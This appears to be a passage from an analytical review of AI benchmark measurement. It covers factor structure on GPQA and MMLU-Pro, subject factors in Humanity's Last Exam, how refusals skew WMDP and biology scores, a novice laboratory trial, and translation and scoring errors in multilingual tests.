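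Hardy and colleagues ask whether knowledge scales while reasoning stagnates, and they group GPQA with BBH under complex reasoning. But they also write that GPQA's designers meant it to probe "deep, specialized knowledge". Both descriptions are fair, because a question about the product of a chemical synthesis may require a model to recall how an unusual reagent behaves and then work through several steps. MMLU-Pro is also mixed, since it aims to measure both problem-solving and general knowledge. The slopes therefore show a difference between two sets of questions, but they can't support labeling one set "knowledge" and the other "reasoning".

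If GPQA's residual reflects reasoning, models that do unexpectedly well on GPQA should also do unexpectedly well on BBH, MuSR or MATH. If it reflects science, they should instead do unexpectedly well on the biology, chemistry and physics questions within MMLU-Pro. The bifactor model can't test either prediction, because it assumes that the benchmarks' own factors are unrelated.

The factor may also have little to do with either. The average model in this data set answered 30.1% of GPQA questions correctly, and guessing gives 25% because each question has four options. The average on MMLU-Pro was 34.0%, but most of its questions have ten options, so guessing gives only about 10%. Many of the GPQA answers must have been guesses. If a model tends to choose the same letter when it doesn't know the answer, it will guess right when that letter is correct and wrong otherwise, and its answers will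 be correlated across questions for reasons unrelated to science. Hardy and colleagues mention such choice biases among the artefacts that can produce residual correlations. Their formula for the probability of a correct answer also has no guessing term, so any patterns that guessing creates have to be captured by the factors.

Two other results are consistent with this explanation. GPQA's own factor was 0.66 lower for models evaluated with a chat template (formatting that marks who is speaking), a difference many times the effect of a tenfold increase in size. That estimate is not very stable (its reliability is 0.44), and models evaluated with a chat template have usually had instruction training, so formatting may not be the whole cause. Even so, one would expect a measure of graduate science to respond more to model size than to the use of a chat template.

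Hardy and colleagues also estimated the reliability of each benchmark's factor. When each benchmark had only its own factor, MMLU-Pro's had a reliability of 0.69. Adding a general factor cut this to 0.29, because most of what MMLU-Pro's questions had in common was general ability. GPQA's factor had a reliability of 0.29 with or without the general factor, so the GPQA answers reflected little general ability, as one would expect of answers that were often guesses.

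A reliability of 0.29 does not mean the factor is pure noise, because it comes from short samples of questions. If, for example, each sample had ten GPQA questions, then by the standard formula for lengthening a test, 100 similar questions would give a reliability of (10 × 0.29) / (1 + 9 × 0.29), or about 0.80. But more questions would also measure a preference for certain answer letters more reliably, so even a high reliability would not show that the models differ in science.

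### What happens when questions change places at random

A structure with many factors can fit well simply because it is flexible. To measure this effect, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels within each sample of questions and fitted the structures again. Each group kept its original size, but the "GPQA" group, for instance, now held a random mixture of science, mathematics, instruction-following and other questions.

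After shuffling, the bifactor model's CFI fell from 0.843 to about 0.797. The general factor alone gives 0.760 with or without shuffling, because it does not use the groups. The six additional factors therefore improve the fit by 0.083 when they correspond to real benchmarks and by 0.037 after shuffling, so about 45% of the improvement remains. For the correlated bifactor model, the improvement falls only from 0.126 to 0.109, so about 87% remains.

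Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly describe the structure that remains after general ability is removed. Some of the surviving improvement may reflect real patterns that cut across benchmarks, such as a shared format, which a random group can partly pick up. The rest would come from flexibility alone, and the control can't separate the two.

Anyone who wants to attribute a residual to a named domain, such as science, therefore has to show that a factor for that domain improves the model's fit clearly more than a factor for an arbitrary set of questions does. Showing that the model fits better with a science factor than without one is not enough, because the arbitrary factor would improve the fit too.

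GPQA in particular may not pass that test. The control shuffled all six benchmarks together, so it gives only a combined result. In the bifactor model, the factors specific to IFEval and MATH had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, while those specific to the other four benchmarks had reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.29. Breaking up the instruction-following and mathematics questions therefore probably caused most of the loss in fit. A more informative control would exchange GPQA questions only with science questions from MMLU-Pro. If the fit hardly changed, the two sets would be measuring the same thing, which would be some evidence for a science factor that extends beyond one benchmark.

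### Specialised expertise in an eight-factor analysis

Maimon and colleagues analysed scores on whole tasks, so a factor in their study can cover several tests of the same kind. They did not define the groups in advance either, which avoids the problem of forcing a factor onto each benchmark. Two of their eight factors have names that suggest expert knowledge:

| Name of factor | Tasks with the largest loadings |
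|---|---|
| Specialized Domain-Knowledge QA | BoolQ 0.84, MedQA 0.80, OpenBookQA 0.68, LegalBench 0.50, GSM8K 0.46 |
| Grad-Level Scientific and Legal Reasoning | GPQA 0.68, Synth-Reason 0.42, TriviaQA 0.42, Legal-Support 0.40, ARB −0.33 |

Maimon and colleagues got the names from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, by giving them short summaries of the leading tasks. The first name suits MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and LegalBench, but it suits the other tasks less well. BoolQ, which has the highest loading, consists of everyday yes/no questions about a passage, and GSM8K is school arithmetic. MMLU, the broadest knowledge exam in the collection, loads mainly on another factor (0.64), alongside tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In Ilić and Gignac's data, MMLU questions were at the centre of the knowledge factor, so the two studies differ on which tests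 belong with knowledge.

The second factor is nearly specific to GPQA. It explains 46% of GPQA's variance (0.68²) and no more than about 18% of any other task's. ARB, another benchmark of advanced reasoning problems, loads negatively, which is hard to reconcile with the factor being a general skill at graduate-level work. Maimon and colleagues attribute GPQA's separate position to its physics derivations, but elsewhere they cite GPQA as an example of "domain-specific depth", which leaves the same ambiguity as in the leaderboard study.

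These loadings are also not comparable with the 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac reported. The eight factors are uncorrelated and there is no general factor above them, so general ability is spread among all eight, and MedQA's loading of 0.80 includes an unknown amount of it. The groupings are fairly stable, since removing 30% of the 60 models at random changed the directions of the factors by less than 14 degrees. MedQA and GPQA therefore probably did rank these models differently, but this stability doesn't make it likely that the difference is between expertise and reasoning.

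### From open models to the frontier of 2026

The models in these data differ most from the strongest models of 2026 in how high they score. For models that score close to chance, GPQA's residual can consist largely of guessing habits. These habits have much less effect on the score of a model that answers most of the questions correctly, and its remaining errors are more likely to reflect missing chemistry knowledge or a failed derivation. The residual among such models would therefore reflect different things. It might be larger or smaller than on the leaderboard, and it might or might not correlate with model size.

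The size slopes are hard to extend in practice because companies rarely disclose how many parameters their leading models have, as Maimon and colleagues found for the proprietary models in their sample. Their open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before they reply. A developer could use this extra work to raise GPQA scores without adding parameters, but the regression has no variable for its length.

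Even within the leaderboard, the results are least secure for the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of by average score, the two rankings correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

Maimon and colleagues provide the one direct check on whether an older structure describes newer models. They estimated their factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error, on a normalised scale, was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. They think the newer models moved within the same set of skills, and note that the largest errors came from a single model family. But errors three to four times as large could also mean that the skills had begun to group differently, and a dozen models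 are too few to decide between these explanations.

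## Biology and chemistry tests

GPQA combines biology, chemistry and physics in one score, and the factor specific to GPQA on the Open LLM Leaderboard may largely reflect guessing habits. Tests that cover one science, or that label each question by subject, are more likely to reveal a skill that general capability does not predict. They also add a new source of error, because many models refuse questions that look dangerous.

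### Subject labels in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, chosen because the language models of the time could not reliably answer them. Its makers sorted the questions into eight subjects, including biology and medicine, chemistry, physics and mathematics. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford University student project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, tested whether these labels correspond to separate abilities. They gave the multiple-choice questions without images to 37 models, kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers, and dropped 85 questions that no model got right. They then fitted an item response model with a single ability to the remaining 428 questions and looked for signs of grouping by subject that it had missed.

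Their most striking figure is a hierarchical omega of 0.998. This statistic estimates the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the general factor. They computed it as

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum_j \left(1-\lambda_j^2\right)}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the loading of question $j$ on the general factor. The usual version has a further term in the denominator for factors that only some questions share, such as a biology factor. Without that term, the formula can't detect such factors. It also approaches 1 as the number of questions grows, because the squared sum grows much faster than the other term. With 428 questions, weak loadings of 0.3 are enough to give 0.977. Suppose each question also loaded 0.5 on a factor for its subject, so that the subject explained 25% of its variance and general ability only 9%. With eight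 subjects of equal size, the usual version would give about 0.73, but the formula above would still give 0.977.

The residual correlations are better evidence, because a subject factor would make them higher within subjects than between subjects. Sharma and colleagues found almost the same average within subjects (−0.462) as between them (−0.466). Biology and medicine accounted for 122 of the 428 questions and more than 40% of the same-subject pairs, so a large biology factor would probably have raised the within-subject average. The 22 chemistry questions accounted for less than 2% of those pairs, so even a strong chemistry factor could have gone unnoticed.

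Both averages are far below zero, so the fitted loadings imply much higher correlations than the answers show. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to right-or-wrong scoring, which weakens ordinary correlations, and argue that it affects both kinds of pair equally. The effect may be unequal, because the mismatch should be greater where loadings are higher, and median discrimination ranged from 0.77 in engineering to 2.63 in computer science. Such an error could hide a modest subject factor.

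They also estimated each model's ability from the biology questions alone. This estimate correlated at 0.87 with ability on the whole exam, which they take as a sign that subject scores add little. Some of that correlation arises because the biology questions make up more than a quarter of the exam. Noise in the shorter test lowers the correlation by an unknown amount. They did not interpret the chemistry estimate, because 22 questions were too few.

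### How much 29 models can show

Tests for people usually have many more test-takers than questions. Here there are many more questions than test-takers, and each question's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from 29 answers, of which about five were correct on average. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, leaves open whether groups of 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models can support separate estimates for each question, since the groups are small and their members are related.

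The HLE results show signs of this problem. The models' estimated abilities had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their raw percentages on the same questions, which is lower than the rank correlation of 0.92 between biology ability and overall ability. Even if the 29 models were independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the biology correlation of 0.87 would run from about 0.73 to 0.94.

The sample also favours a general factor because it runs from small open models such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.7. The exam measures ability least precisely for the strongest models, where a biology residual would matter most. Sharma and colleagues note that their coverage rule removed a disproportionate number of reasoning models. The study makes a dominant biology factor in this exam unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest one or settle whether there is a chemistry factor.

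### WMDP and general reasoning

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, examined what WMDP scores track in a sample of 100 open-weight models.

Ai2 applied BenchMIRT, a form of multidimensional item response theory, to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning and ten to measure safety, but Ai2 did not give the method these labels. Two dimensions dominated, and they reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. One corresponded to the reasoning benchmarks and the other to the tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

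| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with the safety dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |

WMDP correlates negatively with general reasoning because Ai2 counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result. If correct answers earned the points, the correlation would be positive. The signs in the last column have a different cause. The direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary, and higher values on this one apparently indicate less safe behavior, since the scores on HarmBench and WildJailbreak rise when a model refuses harmful requests.

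General reasoning accounts for about 79% of the variance in WMDP scores (0.89²) and about 66% of the variance in GPQA scores, so the test of hazardous knowledge followed general capability more closely than the test of graduate science did. Refusals probably had little effect on WMDP scores in this sample. Refusing raises scores on both WMDP and HarmBench, so if refusals had caused many of the differences in WMDP scores, the two tests would have the same sign in the last column. WMDP has the opposite sign, and its correlation is too small to pass Ai2's significance threshold.

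The other 21% of the variance could partly reflect knowledge of biology or chemistry, but the analysis had little chance of identifying it. WMDP combines three subjects into one score, and none of the other 15 benchmarks is devoted to either science. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All 100 models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

### How refusals create a false biology residual

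Suppose models X and Y have the same general capability, which predicts a score of 60% on a biology test of 200 questions. Each model can answer 120 of the questions correctly. X attempts every question, while Y refuses 40, including 24 that it could have answered correctly.

| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal counts as wrong | 120/200 = 60% | 96/200 = 48% |
| Refused questions are left out | 120/200 = 60% | 96/160 = 60% |
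| A refusal or wrong answer earns the point | 80/200 = 40% | 104/200 = 52% |

Under the first rule, Y has a biology residual of −12 points, although it has as much biology knowledge as X. Under the third rule, which Ai2 used for WMDP, its residual is +12.

Repeating the test would not reveal the mistake, because Y would refuse about the same number of questions again. A second biology test might not reveal it either, because if Y refused 20% of those questions too, both tests would show the same shortfall and the residual would look like a domain factor. The residual could even look like an independent progress path, because if the developer made Y's successor less cautious, its biology score would rise by up to 12 points without any new knowledge.

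Leaving out refused questions works in this example only because Y could have correctly answered the same share of the refused questions as of the others. If it could have answered 30 of the 40 refused questions, its score on the rest would be 90/160, or 56%, and it would again look weaker than X. The fair comparison scores both models on the 160 questions that both attempted, where X would also score 56%.

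Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model Beam with 12 other open models on several biology tests. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-response questions about research scenarios, Beam refused 4.9% of the time and came eighth with 37.9%. Without the refusals, its accuracy was 39.8% and it came sixth. The difference was less than two points, but it moved Beam up two places because the models around it had similar scores.

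### Biology rankings and general capability

For eight of the 13 models, Reflection AI also lists scores on HLE and on GPQA Diamond, the harder subset of GPQA. The eight models rank in the same order on both tests, with Kimi K3 first, Beam sixth and Inkling seventh. This order can serve as a rough general ranking, although both tests contain some biology and chemistry.

If general capability alone determined scores, the specialist tests would rank models in much the same order. Besides World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used three multiple-choice tests on which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting for viruses and other pathogens. Reflection AI used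 the virology test without its image questions.

| Test | Questions | Human expert reference | Kimi K3 | Beam | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology | 107 | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52.0% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen | 100 | 31% | 60.0% | 61.0% | Beam, 61.0% |

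On the two broad biology tests, Kimi K3 and Beam are 10 to 11 points apart, in the same order as in the general ranking. On the two pathogen tests, the gap disappears. Inkling departs from the general ranking even more clearly. It scored 29.7% on HLE, compared with 46.9% for Kimi K3, and was also far behind on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. But on the virology test it came second of the 13 models with 55.5%, five points above Kimi K3.

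This looks more like a residual for virology and pathogens than for biology as a whole. Practical knowledge in general doesn't obviously explain it, since the molecular biology test also covers troubleshooting and uses the same answer format. Refusals don't obviously explain Beam's results either. In a separate benchmark, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, more than all but one of the other models, yet it came first on the pathogen test.

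Chance could explain much of the pattern. With about 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about five points, and running each model three times on the same questions does not remove the error from the choice of questions. The five best models on the pathogen test were within one point of each other, so Beam's first place means little. SecureBio also seems to have made all four tests. A comparable virology test from another organisation would show whether the residual comes from the subject or from SecureBio's way of writing questions.

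If the residual is real, training data are a plausible cause. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company removed hazardous biosecurity material from the models' training data. Reflection AI describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to particular harms for future models. A developer that removes virology texts could leave its model with less knowledge of virology than its general capability implies. Unlike a refusal, this would be a true residual, but a general index could not predict it because it would depend on company policy.

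None of these scores shows whether virology knowledge changes over time independently of general capability. The best model in the original virology study scored 43.8%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), and the best open model in Reflection AI's later comparison scored 56.4%. But the later comparison used a revised test without images, and general capability rose in the same period.

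### A chemistry gap on one test

There is less evidence on chemistry. OpenAI's model card treats biological and chemical risk as one category, but all five tests it describes there are about biology. Reflection AI used the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 highest, followed by GLM-5.2 (77.5%) and Kimi K3 (77.0%). Beam scored 62.4%.

Beam was 15 points behind GLM-5.2, though it trailed that model by only 0.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.5 points on HLE. With 408 questions, sampling error is very unlikely to produce such a gap. Refusals can't have caused it, because Reflection AI did not ask the models to write an answer. It took the letter from A to D that each model rated most probable as that model's answer. A general lack of factual knowledge is also an unlikely cause, as Beam scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on SimpleQA Verified,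 a test of short factual questions (41.8% to 40.9%).

Beam may be weaker at this kind of chemistry, or the scoring method may have lowered its result by making it choose a letter without reasoning first. Beam's developers trained it heavily to work through problems step by step, so this restriction could hurt it more than other models. Separating the two explanations would require a second chemistry test with written answers.

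### Recall, practical knowledge and contamination

A model can do unexpectedly well on a biology test because it recalls many facts, because it has picked up practical knowledge of laboratory work, or because its training data contained the test questions or their sources (contamination). OpenAI used four laboratory tests whose differences help to separate these explanations.

| Test | Answer format | Source of the questions | Human expert reference | Models' results |
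|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Held-out questions | 40% (average) | All above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Unpublished questions | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All between the two |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answer | Errors inserted into published protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | Errors inserted into unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below |

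TroubleshootingBench is the most careful attempt to exclude contamination. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each procedure. A model that had only memorised well-known protocols should do better than expected on ProtocolQA but not on TroubleshootingBench.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on all four tests, so the top scores show no such reversal. Compared with human experts, the models did well on the two multiple-choice tests and poorly on the two short-answer tests, whether or not the underlying protocols were public. Answer format therefore seems to have mattered more than contamination, although the human baselines are not equivalent, since some are averages and others are high percentiles. Recognising a correct statement in a list is easier than diagnosing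 a failed experiment unaided, and an analyst who compared a multiple-choice biology test with a written one could mistake this difference in difficulty for evidence of two kinds of biological skill. These results date from August 2025 and describe an older generation of models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests of practical knowledge are useful for assessing people partly because a virologist who can answer the questions has usually done the work. The same link may not hold for a language model, or for a beginner who relies on one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that link in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

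The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose the models for their results on biology benchmarks, including the virology test, and the models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

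Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, at the low rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

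Participants with models did better on less demanding outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models (P = 0.059). They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the data do not establish it.

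Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model was wrong and did not know what to ask next. The models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. People who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. These difficulties would not appear on a benchmark, where an expert writes the question and only the model's answer is scored.

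Novices seem to gain more from language models on tasks they can do at a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on eight sets of such tasks as novices with the internet alone. They advise against comparing this figure directly with laboratory results because the tasks and measures differ.

Reflection AI had 20 people without a science background spend five hours writing a plan for a hazardous virology project, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but the median in both groups was zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. The exercise can't show whether Beam's good results on the pathogen tests carry over to practical work. Hong's trial can't show this kind of effect either, because its participants could switch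 freely between models. Finding out whether a biology residual matters in the laboratory would require assigning people to models with similar general capability but different biology scores.

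## The same questions asked in different languages

Skill in biology is hard to compare across tests because each test has its own questions. A model's performance is easier to compare across languages because translators can keep the questions the same. The model's English score then shows how well it handles the subject, and any drop in Swahili must come from the language, the translation or the scoring. The ECI has no benchmark devoted to a language other than English, so it would not reflect such a drop.

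Two widely used translated tests are MGSM and Global MMLU. MGSM consists of 250 school arithmetic problems, which professional translators turned from English into ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Global MMLU extends the MMLU exam to 42 languages.

When scores drop from one language to another, part of the drop may be the same for every model. Suppose models average 80% in English and 60% in Swahili. An index could account for this shared 20-point gap by treating the Swahili version as a harder benchmark. But if two models both score 80% in English, and one scores 70% in Swahili while the other scores 50%, they have residuals of +10 and −10 points relative to the 60% average.

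### How well question difficulty carries over

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions keep their statistical properties when translated. The models were leading instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They gave MGSM in 11 languages to 102 models and 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models, and marked each of the 568,900 answers right or wrong.

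They sorted the answers into 53 tables, one for each language of MGSM and one for each combination of language and subject area in Global MMLU. They then fitted three item response models to each table separately. The first model gives each question only a difficulty, the second adds discrimination, and the third also adds guessing. Because each language was fitted separately, a question's difficulty could differ between Swahili and English. They then compared how the questions ranked from easiest to hardest in each language.

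A question's difficulty in one language moderately predicted its difficulty in another. With the simplest model, the rank correlation of question difficulty between two languages averaged 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on Global MMLU. On MGSM, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.29 between French and Swahili and 0.19 between French and Telugu.

Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half in the same language, the two sets of discrimination values correlated at about 0.61. Noise is therefore not the main reason for the low correlation between languages, since correcting for it would raise the 0.10 only to about 0.14. The questions that best separate strong models from weak ones in English are mostly different from those that do so in Swahili.

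It is less clear whether model ability carries over, because Dhar and colleagues did not report how models' abilities correlate across languages. They used one language's fit to choose the most informative half of the questions, then checked whether that half ranked models in another language as the full test did. On MGSM, the median rank correlation with the full test was 0.95, but randomly chosen halves did just as well (0.96). On Global MMLU, it was 0.88, compared with about 0.70 for random halves. These figures are useful for shortening a test, but they could be high even if a model's ability in Swahili had little to do with its ability in English.

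Dhar and colleagues also grouped languages by how similarly the models scored in them. Telugu and Swahili were the most isolated on MGSM. On Global MMLU, Swahili fell into the same group as the European languages, so whether it is an exception depends on the test.

### Questions that are harder in one language

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder in one language than in another for models of equal ability. The simplest item response model has no guessing term and gives every question a discrimination of 1, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in English and 0 in Swahili, and two questions have a difficulty of 0 in English.

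| Question | Difficulty in English | Success in English | Difficulty in Swahili | Success in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DIF | 0 | 73% | 0 | 50% |
| With DIF | 0 | 73% | 1.14 | 24% |

The model's success rate falls by 23 points on the question without DIF because its ability is lower in Swahili. It falls by 49 points on the question with DIF, and the additional 26 points come from the question itself.

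Models would give the same answers whether they were less able in Swahili or every question was harder in Swahili, so the Swahili and English scales need a common anchor. Dhar and colleagues anchored the scales with the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining question differed in difficulty from its English version.

On MGSM, an average of 48% of the tested questions showed significant DIF, and the rate was highest in Swahili and Telugu, at 63%. The average shift in difficulty, up or down, was 1.14, the same as in the example. On Global MMLU, the rate was between 21% and 27% in five languages but 69% in Swahili, where the average shift was 2.67.

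Dhar and colleagues conclude that differential item functioning (DIF) comes from specific questions rather than from a language as a whole, so revising or removing those questions could in principle fix it. That is less convincing for Swahili on Global MMLU, where more than two thirds of the tested questions show DIF. Guessing could also be a cause. If small models mostly guess in Swahili, they will get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, however hard the questions are in English. The easy questions will then look unusually hard in Swahili and the hard ones unusually easy, and an item response model without a guessing term will treat both as DIF.

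Questions' order of difficulty agreed better between languages in science and medicine (average correlation 0.59) than in the other subjects (0.49). Yet science and mathematics questions had the highest rate of differential item functioning (DIF), at 45%. These findings could both be true if science questions vary more in difficulty, because a large shift in a question's difficulty between languages would then change the order less.

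DIF mostly adds to the shared gap. A badly translated question is harder for every model, so it lowers the average score in that language but changes the ranking of models little. It creates residuals only if the mistake lowers some models' scores more than others'.

### Translation errors and misread answers

In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues looked for errors in MGSM after noticing that strong models did badly even in French, which has plenty of training data. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

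Some of the translations were wrong. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, while the German version asks how many are. A model that understood the German correctly would be marked wrong. Another translation turned Tuesday into Thursday, but most models worked out the intended meaning.

The scoring program also made mistakes with numbers. It read them by English conventions, so it misread the French "2.000", which means two thousand. It also failed to match Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma models often used, to the expected answers. Improving only how the program read numbers raised GPT-5's score in French to 90.0% and Gemma3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%.

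Peter and colleagues then replaced faulty translations and clarified 22 of the English questions. These are some of the scores (%) before and after all the corrections:

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 99.6 | 94.0 → 98.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 92.8 → 99.2 | 95.6 → 100 |
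| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 | 88.4 → 98.0 | 92.0 → 95.6 |
| Gemma3 27B | 98.4 → 100 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 | 85.6 → 93.6 | 90.4 → 95.2 |
| Gemma3 12B | 94.4 → 97.2 | 74.0 → 85.6 | 81.2 → 85.2 | 83.2 → 90.4 | 88.0 → 89.6 |

For the strongest models, the gap almost disappeared. Across all 11 languages, GPT-5's best and worst scores were only 1.6 points apart.

The correction method made this result more likely. Peter and colleagues retranslated a question when most of the strong models failed it, and retranslated or reworded it again if the models still failed. This could also remove questions that were hard for a real linguistic reason. The strongest models now score close to 100%, so the test can't reveal any remaining differences between them.

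The smaller models still had clear gaps. After the corrections, gpt-oss-20b was about ten points behind Gemma3 27B in Swahili but four points ahead in Telugu. A score of 81% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the Swahili difference is unlikely to be due to chance and looks like a real residual for one language.

Misread answers are more likely than translation errors to create a false residual, because whether an answer is misread depends on how the model writes it. Before the corrections, Gemma3 27B seemed to be 37 points worse than gpt-oss-20b in Bengali, and repeating the test would have given much the same result. The corrections reduced the gap to under four points. Dhar and colleagues seem to have used the uncorrected MGSM, so these errors may partly explain why French had such low correlations with Swahili and Telugu.

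### Models with equal English scores

Strong models can differ more on a harder translated test. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned version of MMLU-Pro that Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated into 28 languages. Other language models checked the translations, and professional translators rated a sample in 15 of the languages. The average rating for accuracy was 4.70 out of 5 in Chinese, but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba, so translation errors probably add somewhat more to the gap in those two languages.

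The following table compares the scores (%) of two groups of models with similar results in English:

| Model | English | Bengali | Telugu | Thai | Swahili | Yoruba | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 65.9 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 53.4 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 47.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 80.7 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 70.8 | 49.3 | 46.4 |
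| Qwen3-32B | 71.8 | 57.1 | 51.0 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |
| Phi4-14B | 71.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 | 51.7 | 35.2 | 23.1 | 11.5 |

The first four models score within 1.2 points of each other in English but span 21 points in Zulu. Qwen3-32B and Phi4-14B score almost the same in English but are 27 points apart in Telugu. Even the short version of the test has 588 scored questions per language, which gives a standard error of about two points, so chance can't explain differences this large.

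Scores from 12 of the 15 models in Xuan and colleagues' main table allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance English scores explain, which the paper did not calculate. The other three models have suspect scores. GPT-4o scored ten points lower in English than in German, which is implausible. In several languages, InternLM3-8B and Aya-32B scored far below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring program could not find an answer in their output.

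Among the 12 models, English scores explain about 84% of the variance in Spanish, 68% in Swahili, 55% in Telugu and 45% in Zulu. The residuals correlate at 0.91 between Swahili and Zulu, 0.81 between Swahili and Telugu, and 0.64 between Telugu and Zulu, so a model that does better in one of these languages than its English score predicts tends to do so in the others too. This pattern is consistent with a domain factor for languages with little training data. Such a factor can't explain all the differences between models, because Qwen3-235B was the best of the first four models in Bengali and Telugu and the worst in Zulu.

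Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and four of them are versions of Qwen3. All the language versions also share the same questions, translator and answer format, so part of the common residual could be specific to MMLU-ProX. English scores may also overstate the general capability of some models. For example, a small model trained heavily on material that resembles English exams would look weak in every other language.

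### Tests beyond translated exams

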